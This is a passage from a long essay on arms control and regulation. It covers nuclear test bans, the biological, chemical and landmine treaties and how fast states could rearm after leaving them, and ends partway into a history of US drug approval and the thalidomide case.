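The two governments mostly kept the dispute private. In December 1971, a State Department official told a British diplomat that a "gentlemen's agreement" against publicising radioactive leaks suited both superpowers. Under the American reading of the treaty, both countries had violated it, the Soviet Union many times. But neither government wanted to encourage opposition to all nuclear tests, as a public accusation would have done, and the leaks released far less radioactive material than open-air tests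 had.

### Did dearer tests slow the spread of the bomb?

Kennedy wanted a test ban largely to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said that by the 1970s the world might have fifteen, twenty or twenty-five nuclear powers. A treaty that moved tests underground would at least make them more expensive. Some of his advisers doubted that this would stop a determined government but, according to one account, "believed it was worth a try".

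Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but the cost of testing explains little of the difference. In April 1964, a committee of American intelligence agencies looked for practical obstacles to underground testing and found that neither geology nor cost would deter a new nuclear power. The committee thought such a country would need at least one test and would probably succeed on its first attempt.

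Later events support the committee's view on cost. India, Pakistan and North Korea were all poor countries, yet they made their first tests underground, in 1974, 1998 and 2006. China made its first test in the atmosphere in October 1964, although the treaty's sponsors had hoped to isolate it. American security guarantees and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 better explain why other states never tried. The 1963 treaty may have helped by making tests less respectable, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the guarantees and the 1968 treaty.

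### A limit of 150 kilotons

Nixon's Pentagon still opposed a complete ban, while the Soviet Union kept seeking one. In 1974 the two governments settled on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty then spent years in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts.

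Much of that argument arose from differences in the rock beneath the two countries' test sites. American analysts estimated the size of a Soviet explosion from its seismic waves, using what they had learned in Nevada. The ground at the main Soviet test site carries waves more efficiently, so the same explosion there looks larger from a distance. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty entered into force two years later.

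The 150-kiloton limit did little to constrain warhead designers. They could test the first stage of a thermonuclear warhead, a fission bomb, in full because its yield is far below 150 kilotons, and they could test the second stage at reduced power. In the 1980s the United States developed the W88, a submarine missile warhead with an estimated yield of 475 kilotons, without testing it at that strength. President Carter thought the limit irrelevant and tried to negotiate an end to all tests, but he failed because of the Pentagon's doubts and the Cold War.

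### The comprehensive ban

The tests stopped when the Cold War ended, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union held its last test on 24 October 1990, and the United States held its last in September 1992. France and China each insisted on a final series of tests, which they finished in 1996. By then, diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva were completing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The conference requires unanimity and India would not agree, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996.

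The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere, for any purpose, but does not define an explosion. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises understand "explosion" to mean any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Under this standard, called zero yield, the tiny chain reactions that Los Alamos produced during the 1958 moratorium would be illegal.

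A network of stations checks for violations by recording seismic waves, low-frequency sound in the air and sound in the oceans, and by sampling the air for radioactive particles and gases. The plan is for 337 facilities, and more than 90 percent of the network was ready by November 2026. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, gave these figures in an interview with Chernenko for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*.

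The treaty has never entered into force because it requires ratification by all 44 named states that had nuclear weapons or reactors when it was drawn up. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) lists the nine holdouts. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate, where ratification would need 67 votes, rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents doubted that anyone could verify compliance and that American warheads would stay reliable without tests. Elsewhere support is nearly universal, with 188 signatures and, since Tonga joined in 2026, 179 ratifications.

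The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but governments have mostly behaved as if it were. According to AP, they carried out more than 2,000 tests in the half-century before 1996 and have carried out fewer than a dozen since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the treaty, so no signatory has openly broken the ban. The treaty did not start the halt, since three of the five older nuclear powers had already stopped or nearly stopped testing when negotiations began in 1994. But it has probably discouraged a return to testing, because any government that resumed would now offend almost every other.

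### What designers can do without an explosion

A complete ban stops designers from testing whether a new weapon works. This matters most for thermonuclear weapons and for light missile warheads, which leave little margin for error. A country new to these weapons may still have much to learn after its first attempts. India's government announced a successful thermonuclear test in 1998, but K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the tests, said in 2009 that the device had fallen well short of its planned yield.

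A test ban hinders countries with a long record of tests much less than countries without one. In the 1990s the United States set up a programme called stockpile stewardship to keep its warheads working without nuclear tests. Its laboratories take old warheads apart to look for signs of ageing and replace worn components. They also run computer simulations and check them against the results of past tests. At the National Ignition Facility in California, physicists fire lasers at tiny fuel capsules to briefly create conditions like those inside a thermonuclear explosion.

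The same programme includes subcritical experiments, in which engineers use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The zero-yield standard permits these experiments, which help engineers learn how the metal behaves under extreme pressure. The United States has carried out more than thirty of them in tunnels in Nevada. Each year the directors of the weapons laboratories advise the president on whether any fault in the stockpile requires a nuclear test, and so far none has.

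Under stewardship, American engineers have modified old weapons as well as preserved them. They have given a Cold War bomb a guided tail and turned some submarine warheads into low-yield versions. They are now developing a new warhead, the W93, which officials say will draw on designs proven in earlier tests. The ban appears to have kept the nuclear parts of weapons close to designs tested before 1992, but it has not prevented new weapons with new military uses.

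The simplest nuclear bombs don't need to be tested. In a gun-type weapon, an explosive charge drives one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima without having tested the design. The Trinity test three weeks earlier was of the more complicated plutonium bomb, the type later used on Nagasaki. In 1957 the CIA concluded that a country willing to accept inefficient bombs of the Hiroshima type could do without testing, according to the National Security Archive.

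South Africa later built nuclear weapons without testing them. It drilled test shafts in the Kalahari desert, but international pressure led it to give up its plans for a test there in 1977, after Soviet satellites spotted the site and the United States joined the protests. It went on to build six gun-type devices and dismantled all of them around 1990. For a government building this type of weapon, the hard part is making the enriched uranium, which a test ban does not restrict.

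A test ban restricts some countries far more than others. It has relatively little effect on the United States and Russia, and it does not prevent a country from building a first crude weapon. It most restricts a state that has a basic bomb and wants a compact thermonuclear warhead for a missile. North Korea was in that position, and its six tests show how important its leaders considered testing.

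### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

When Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, it said it was matching the position of the United States. It remains a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. The withdrawal has changed little in practice so far. Russia finished the last of its 32 monitoring facilities in December 2023 and still sends their data to the treaty's headquarters in Vienna.

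A more serious challenge came at the end of October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, as his administration calls the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses why his meaning was unclear. The Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and it regularly does so without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests, and others thought he meant missile tests. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions, but Trump kept accusing Russia and China of secret tests, which both countries deny.

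President Putin answered within a week, saying on 5 November that Russia would keep to its treaty obligations but would respond if the United States or another party carried out a full test. The Russian authorities also ordered precautionary preparations at the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya, according to Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний*.

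The American accusations concern very small explosions. The State Department has voiced suspicions about Russia and China since 2019, and early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a low-yield nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, points out that nobody has independently confirmed this and that the seismic data are inconclusive. It concedes that a very small nuclear explosion could go undetected by the monitoring network, or could produce a signal indistinguishable from that of a chemical blast or a minor earthquake.

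A government can make a nuclear test harder to detect by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, detonated conventional explosives beneath the Nevada desert to study these weakened signals. NNSA (2026) described the experiment as a way to improve the detection of low-yield tests. The cavity was about 300 metres down, according to the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi (*ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*).

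Inspectors on the ground could settle many such suspicions. In November 2026, some 250 experts practised in the Namibian desert by searching for traces of an imaginary test. It was the organisation's third exercise on this scale, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). But the treaty allows real inspections only once it is in force. The United States is accusing China of cheating, yet inspections cannot begin until both countries ratify the treaty, which neither has done.

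If explosive tests resumed, the United States might gain less than its rivals, because it already has results from more than a thousand tests, compared with China's 45. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test with their own to catch up in nuclear knowledge. Luckey's argument about electronics would still apply, since past tests could not cover equipment that did not yet exist, but an underground test would address only part of it.

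On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set no limits on weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). American and Chinese officials had met quietly during the year to discuss the alleged Chinese tests. Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. As of early December 2026, the last nuclear test that any government had acknowledged was North Korea's in September 2017.

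## Can development itself be banned?

A full-chain ban is meant to stop a weapon before anyone owns it. Between 1972 and 1997, governments adopted such bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and antipersonnel landmines. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the ban on them. Under the chemical weapons ban, eight countries destroyed all the weapons they had declared, but Syria kept some undeclared and continued to use them. Five European countries left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026, and it is not yet clear how long they will take to regain the weapons they gave up.

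### A ban defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the UN's disarmament office. Under Article I, each party promises never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The promise also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

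Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germs by purpose rather than by name. A vaccine laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria, but a government may not grow them by the ton to fill bombs. Lawyers call this a general-purpose test, and it covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972. In August 2026 the Brazilian diplomat who chairs talks on strengthening the treaty mentioned recent reports of scientists using AI to design viruses unknown in nature. The ban applies to these without any amendment. The drawback is that outsiders have to judge intentions, because the treaty sets no quantity limits that an inspector could check instead.

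The treaty does not mention research, but some experiments are still illegal because scientists need a peaceful reason to hold the agent. Even so, scientists can learn a great deal about how a germ survives in the air before anyone could show that they were developing a weapon.

Article I does not mention use, which left some doubt about whether the treaty banned it, because many governments had reserved the right to retaliate under the Geneva Protocol. The preamble, as NTI reprints it, expresses a determination "to exclude completely the possibility" of anyone using germs as weapons, and a state can hardly use a weapon it is not allowed to possess. Iran proposed adding the word "use" to the treaty, but the other parties preferred not to reopen the text. The members then issued a declaration against use in 1996.

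The most serious gap in the Biological Weapons Convention is its lack of an inspection system. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military value in them, and his government was willing to sign without a way to check on the Soviet Union. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. No government complained to the Council until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. The Council voted down Russia's request for an inquiry.

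### Biopreparat

The United States had destroyed its biological arsenal by 1973, but in 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept about eleven grams of shellfish poison in defiance of Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. In January 1976 the heads of all federal departments certified that they were complying with the treaty.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official keepers, along with the United States and Britain. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that openly made vaccines and medicines while secretly working on weapons. The army already had its own germ laboratories. Biopreparat added civilian scientists who could apply the new techniques of genetic engineering, and provided a plausible reason to buy equipment. Its institutes worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

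The programme's size is uncertain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief until he left for the United States in 1992, put its staff at more than 30,000, and the staff of the whole programme, including the army's laboratories, at about 60,000. Other estimates for Biopreparat reach 40,000. Secrecy rules kept even senior managers from seeing everything. Totals also depend on whether they include the many employees who did real civilian work or guarded the buildings. Russia has never opened the archives that might settle the matter.

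In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation the following year but had no right to inspect the site. In 1992 a team visited the city, led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had once found the Soviet explanation plausible. The team mapped where the victims had been on the likely day of the leak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died of anthrax farther along the same line.

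Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts then pressed for visits, and in January 1991 they toured four sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and banned it by decree that April. Russia told the United Nations that offensive work had continued until March 1992.

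The treaty therefore stopped the American programme, or at least confirmed a decision to stop it, while the Soviet programme grew. Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans had only hidden theirs. Inspections might have eased that suspicion. The Soviet military laboratories have never admitted foreign inspectors, and the US State Department says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

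Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, takes a more favourable view. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he argues that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and that the treaty played a major part in this. Few countries have built them, but it is hard to establish how much the treaty contributed, because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and governments that wanted a deterrent had better options.

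### The failed inspection protocol

In 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate the inspections that the treaty lacked. A 1997 report by the group shows that one diplomat was responsible for definitions and "objective criteria", and another for measures to promote compliance. By 2001 the group had a draft that would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept some visits to them, and allow investigations when another member suspected a breach.

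On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that visits would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. Scharre and Lamberth describe the same difficulty in arms control generally, where openness that reassures a rival can also reveal a country's weaknesses. The objection had some force, because the visitors who saw Biopreparat's fermenters in 1991 could not prove what they were for. Even so, a right to investigate outbreaks could have brought foreign doctors to Sverdlovsk in 1979 rather than 1992.

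A few weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could produce germs. Officials said both projects were defensive, intended to learn what an enemy could do. That may well have been true, but other countries had only the officials' word for it, and the United States would probably have been suspicious of a rival that did the same.

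Negotiations have restarted but have not led to inspections. In 2022 the members created a working group to examine compliance, among other topics. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* by CBW Events. The text under discussion in August 2026 would establish one body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation, and would leave verification to a further working group. The United States has questioned whether any result should be "legally-binding". Iran and Russia have also raised objections, and every decision needs consensus.

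By the end of the August session, the delegates had informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That percentage overstates their progress, because they can still reject the whole document and the hardest disputes are in the remainder. The Italian ambassador, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". As of early December 2026, only the session of 7–11 December remained before the group reports to a review conference in 2027.

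### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997, applies the same general-purpose test. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The convention also adds lists of chemicals, detailed reporting rules and a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW employs several hundred people, whereas the biological treaty has a handful of officials in Geneva.

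The lists, called schedules, sort chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry needs them. A plant's duties depend on its schedule and its annual output:

| Group | Example | Civilian use | Report to the OPCW above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | 100 grams | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, which can become mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne for most precursors | 10 tonnes for most precursors |
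| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many solvents | Very wide | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has thirty days to declare any chemical weapons, the factories that made them and its relevant industrial plants. Inspectors count the munitions, seal the stores and watch the weapons being destroyed. The country may keep no more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks.

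The OPCW continues to monitor the chemical industry after the weapons have been destroyed. Each year, governments collect figures from their chemical companies and send them to the OPCW, which chooses the plants to inspect. A Schedule 2 plant normally gets 48 hours' notice and a Schedule 3 plant 120 hours. The inspectors compare the plant's records with its tanks and pipework, may take samples, and check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW can visit only a small fraction of the roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection each year.

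Inspectors cannot find a factory on these visits if the government has not declared it. The treaty therefore also allows challenge inspections, which any member can request at a suspicious site in another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can block the request within twelve hours by a three-quarters majority. The accused government cannot refuse the inspection, and it may learn of it only twelve hours before the team lands. But it can cover sensitive equipment, negotiate over which rooms the inspectors see, and delay their entry to the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive.

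No government has ever asked for a challenge inspection. An accuser would be publicly embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a request to inspect one of its own bases in return. The power to request one may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state.

### Destroyed arsenals and hidden ones

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had the most, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in 2017. The United States burned or neutralised the last of its declared weapons in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles. Both countries missed the final 2012 deadline because the work was expensive and people living near the depots feared leaks. But inspectors watched the destruction, and the members also destroyed or converted all 97 of their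 declared production plants.

Syria is the clearest case of cheating. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack had killed hundreds of people in a suburb of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of which foreign ships carried away for destruction. Yet a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syria's air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and OPCW investigators later blamed Syrian forces for several chlorine attacks by helicopter. Chlorine is on none of the convention's schedules because so many industries use it, but the general-purpose test still forbids its use as a weapon.

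In 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any country. Inspectors had found gaps in Syria's declarations from the start but could not force it to fill them. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit places he had concealed, and the OPCW said more than a hundred sites might need attention.

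Russia's record also raises doubts about whether the treaty's checks can detect small quantities. In March 2018 a nerve agent of the Novichok family poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Soviet chemists had developed Novichok agents before the treaty, and Russia had never declared any. The agents were not on the treaty's schedules until 2020, although the general-purpose test already banned them as weapons. A few grams of such an agent would be useless to an army, but a system that counts chemicals by the tonne would not find them.

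The OPCW has found tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches during the war with Russia. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas against rioters but bans it as a method of warfare. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, which Russia denied. The convention has got rid of the arsenals that could have supplied a large gas war, but it has been less effective against governments that want small amounts for assassinations or local attacks.

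### Did inspections make the difference?

Biopreparat grew under a ban that nobody checked, while countries destroyed tens of thousands of tonnes of gas under one that inspectors enforced. This suggests that inspections help, but the two weapons also differ in ways that would matter under any treaty. An army needs thousands of tonnes of gas to fight a war, along with depots, filled shells and specialised plants, all of which are hard to hide. Germs multiply, so a government can keep a few vials and grow more when it wants them, in equipment that also makes vaccines or beer.

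The biological treaty also had to last through two more decades of Cold War rivalry, whereas the chemical treaty opened for signature just after the Cold War, when both superpowers already wanted to get rid of ageing shells. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and Washington and Moscow agreed in 1990 to stop production. Inspections made those promises easier to keep, but both governments had already accepted that they could do without chemical weapons.

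Iraq allows a closer comparison of chemical and biological weapons, because after the 1991 Gulf War the UN Security Council sent one organisation to find both there, with much wider powers than the OPCW has. Iraq declared a large chemical arsenal within weeks, though it hid its work on the nerve agent VX. Inspectors supervised the destruction of most of the arsenal by 1994. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until July 1995, by which time the inspectors had discovered that it had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Its main biological weapons factory had passed for an animal-feed plant.

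The Iraqi case suggests that inspections can work against biological weapons, but that they take longer and need much greater access. The inspections took four years in a defeated country under sanctions, and the decisive evidence came from trade records rather than the factory. The rejected protocol of 2001 would have given its inspectors much less power, so they might have missed a programme like Iraq's. The protocol might still have made a programme the size of Biopreparat harder to run.

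### The ban on landmines

The treaty on antipersonnel mines has no permanent inspectors either. Governments report on their own stocks, and campaigners check what they can. But a mine is easier to define than a biological weapon, because a device that explodes when someone steps on it has no civilian use. The 122 countries that signed in Ottawa in December 1997 promised never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer such mines. They also had to destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten.

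Most members have kept these promises. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, citing the Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey. But Russia, China and the United States never joined, and Russia has the world's largest stockpile. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, five of its neighbours decided they could no longer do without the weapon and became the first countries to leave the treaty.

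The military case for mines had become stronger. In 2023 Russian minefields helped to halt a Ukrainian counteroffensive along a defensive line more than 800 kilometres long. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) also points to a legal reason for leaving quickly. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a member notifies the UN, but a member that is at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. This rule, meant to keep countries in the treaty when they most want mines, therefore gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave while they were still at peace.

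Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gives the dates of notification, and the mine-clearance charity MAG the dates on which the exits took effect:

| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left | What it has to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | A supply of mines and trained troops, if it decides to use them; in March 2025 its defence minister said it had no such plans |
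| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | A supply, perhaps from Finland, and training |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Stocks and training; it planned domestic production from 2026 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Factories, a stock of one million mines and training for conscripts |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Production and a planned stock of almost 15 million |

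The five exits from the Mine Ban Treaty are the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Lebanon joined in 2026, bringing the membership to 162. The five countries broke no rules by leaving, so compliance, narrowly defined, was good. But the treaty failed to bind them when they most wanted mines.

Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the suspension unlawful. Ukraine says that when it joined, nobody could have foreseen the invasion. Delval and Rogers find this argument hard to sustain, since the treaty's purpose is to restrain the use of mines in war. The 2026 edition of the survey accuses Ukraine of making and using mines while still bound by the treaty, according to The National's *Landmine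 casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Some are 3D-printed, and others are dropped by drones.

### How long it takes to rearm

Finland's exit from the mine ban treaty shows how a ban on production lengthens breakout time, the time a country needs to get a weapon again after leaving a treaty. Finland had destroyed its million mines by August 2015, according to an analysis on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service. It announced in April 2025 that it would leave the treaty, gave notice in July, and completed its withdrawal in January 2026. The army started preparing to buy new mines only then, because the treaty forbids members to develop or acquire them until the day they leave.

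In October 2026 the army was still asking companies whether they were interested in making the mines, Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reported. About half a dozen Finnish firms have the capacity. The army wants to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and start production in 2028, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. On that schedule, the first mines will be produced two to three years after the exit. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) expects the full order to arrive only in the 2030s, at least four years after the exit. The schedule has already slipped once, since officials expected Finnish production to begin in 2026 when Lehto reported on the plans for Reuters in July 2025.

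The delay comes from choosing designs, finding manufacturers, setting up production and building up stocks. Soldiers also need training, which Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* says Finland is introducing gradually for conscripts from 2026. Money is not the main obstacle, as the planned price is about €100 a mine, and the technology is more than a century old.

If the treaty had banned only the use of mines, Finland would still have had its million mines in January 2026, and probably soldiers who knew how to lay them. It could have mined its border as soon as the treaty stopped applying. Similarly, Britain and Germany could have broken the Geneva Protocol and used gas in 1939 with orders and some preparation, without building a new chemical industry. Diplomats could write a six-month notice period into either kind of ban, but a government that still had mines could ignore it.

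Poland may move faster. It finished destroying its stock of more than a million antipersonnel mines in 2016, but it could begin producing new ones by the end of 2026, ten months after leaving the treaty, according to the Landmine Monitor as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. One likely reason is that the treaty never covered anti-vehicle mines. The Polish company Belma makes them, according to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*, and a firm that already handles fuses and explosives has less to learn. Building the stockpile will take longer, since Poland wants nearly fifteen times as many mines as it destroyed.

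Breakout time also depends on other countries. Finland could buy mines abroad instead of waiting for its own factories, but many of its defence partners are still in the treaty, which bars them from selling it mines. If more supplier countries left the treaty, the wait would be shorter for everyone. Finnish officers already see the Baltic states and Poland as possible customers for Finnish mines.

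A country at war may also accept fewer or less reliable mines. Ukraine had never finished destroying its Soviet-era mines, and it added improvised ones without waiting for a peacetime purchasing programme. A desperate government could therefore have cruder mines much sooner than Finland's timetable, which is for a careful government rebuilding a full stock of reliable ones.

Even when a ban covers production, a government may need little time to make biological weapons. Soviet planners kept factories on standby, including a large one at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, so that they could fill weapons with fresh anthrax if war came without storing much in peacetime. Destroying stockpiles limits biological weapons less than landmines, because the mines themselves are most of what an army needs, while a government that destroys its germs can still have a legal reason to keep its scientists and fermenters.

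## How does approval before sale shape what gets developed?

Governments ban nerve gas and landmines to reduce their number. Most require approval before a drug can be sold, rather than banning drugs, because they want new medicines. In the United States, experiments on people also need approval. The requirement affects laboratory work too, because few companies will pay to develop a drug they don't expect to sell. Economists have argued since the 1970s about how many useful drugs it has kept from reaching patients.

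### A gate that opened by itself

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial solvent. Nobody had checked whether the mixture was poisonous, and no law required anyone to. The mixture killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

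The following year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within sixty days, a period it could extend to 180 days at most, the application took effect automatically and the company could sell the drug.

According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, the 1938 law also let companies freely supply qualified investigators with drugs that the FDA had not yet cleared, as long as the label said they were for investigational use.

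### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in the late 1950s, and doctors soon also prescribed it for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a scientific history of the drug, companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell, of Cincinnati, applied to sell it in the United States as Kevadon. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined a month earlier. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug.

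Kelsey thought the safety evidence was weak. British reports of nerve damage in long-term users added to her doubts, and she asked whether the drug could harm a foetus. Whenever the company's answers fell short, she declared the application incomplete, which restarted the sixty-day review period. The application was still pending in November 1961, when German doctors linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs and Grünenthal withdrew the drug. Richardson-Merrell then gave up its application. Worldwide, thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children.

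Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but doctors still gave it to about 20,000 patients while the application was pending, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Richardson-Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and seventeen later reported having babies with deformities.

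This was legal because the tablets were investigational supplies, but there was little real investigation. The journalist Gardiner Harris described on The Diane Rehm Show's *Thalidomide and FDA* (2010) how companies of the time sent pills to doctors around the country, who tried them on patients and asked how they felt. There were no control groups, and nobody really knew how much thalidomide was in the country.

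### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. He complained that companies charged high prices for new drugs that often did little. His bill was struggling until the thalidomide story broke in July 1962, and Congress passed a revised version unanimously that October.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, summarises the main changes. A company now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it could not sell the drug until the FDA approved it, even if the time limit had passed. The company also had to submit its plans for trials on people, and the FDA could change or stop them at any point. The law required researchers to obtain patients' consent in most cases.

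The thalidomide disaster led Congress to require proof that drugs were effective, but this requirement had little to do with what had gone wrong. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, and the FDA had kept it off the market under the old law. Patients had received the tablets through trials, and the new controls on trials closed that gap.

The FDA also had to review the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. Over the next two decades it judged about three in ten of some 3,400 products ineffective for what their makers claimed. Kefauver was therefore right that many useless drugs were on sale, but the review did not show whether his remedy did more good than harm.

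### The steps a drug goes through today

A company can make a compound and test it on cells and animals without the FDA's permission. Before giving the compound to a person, the company must file an application that covers the drug's laboratory and animal test results, how the company makes it, and how the trial will run (Mondaq, *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program*, 2026). The thirty-day wait described earlier then begins.

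| Step | Who takes the drug | What the company is trying to learn | What it needs before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Nobody | Whether the compound does anything useful, and what a safe first dose might be | Thirty days without an FDA objection, and an ethics board's approval |
| Phase 1 | Usually 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers | How the body handles the drug, and which doses people tolerate | A trial plan filed with the FDA, and an ethics board's approval |
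| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether there are signs of benefit, and common side effects | The same |
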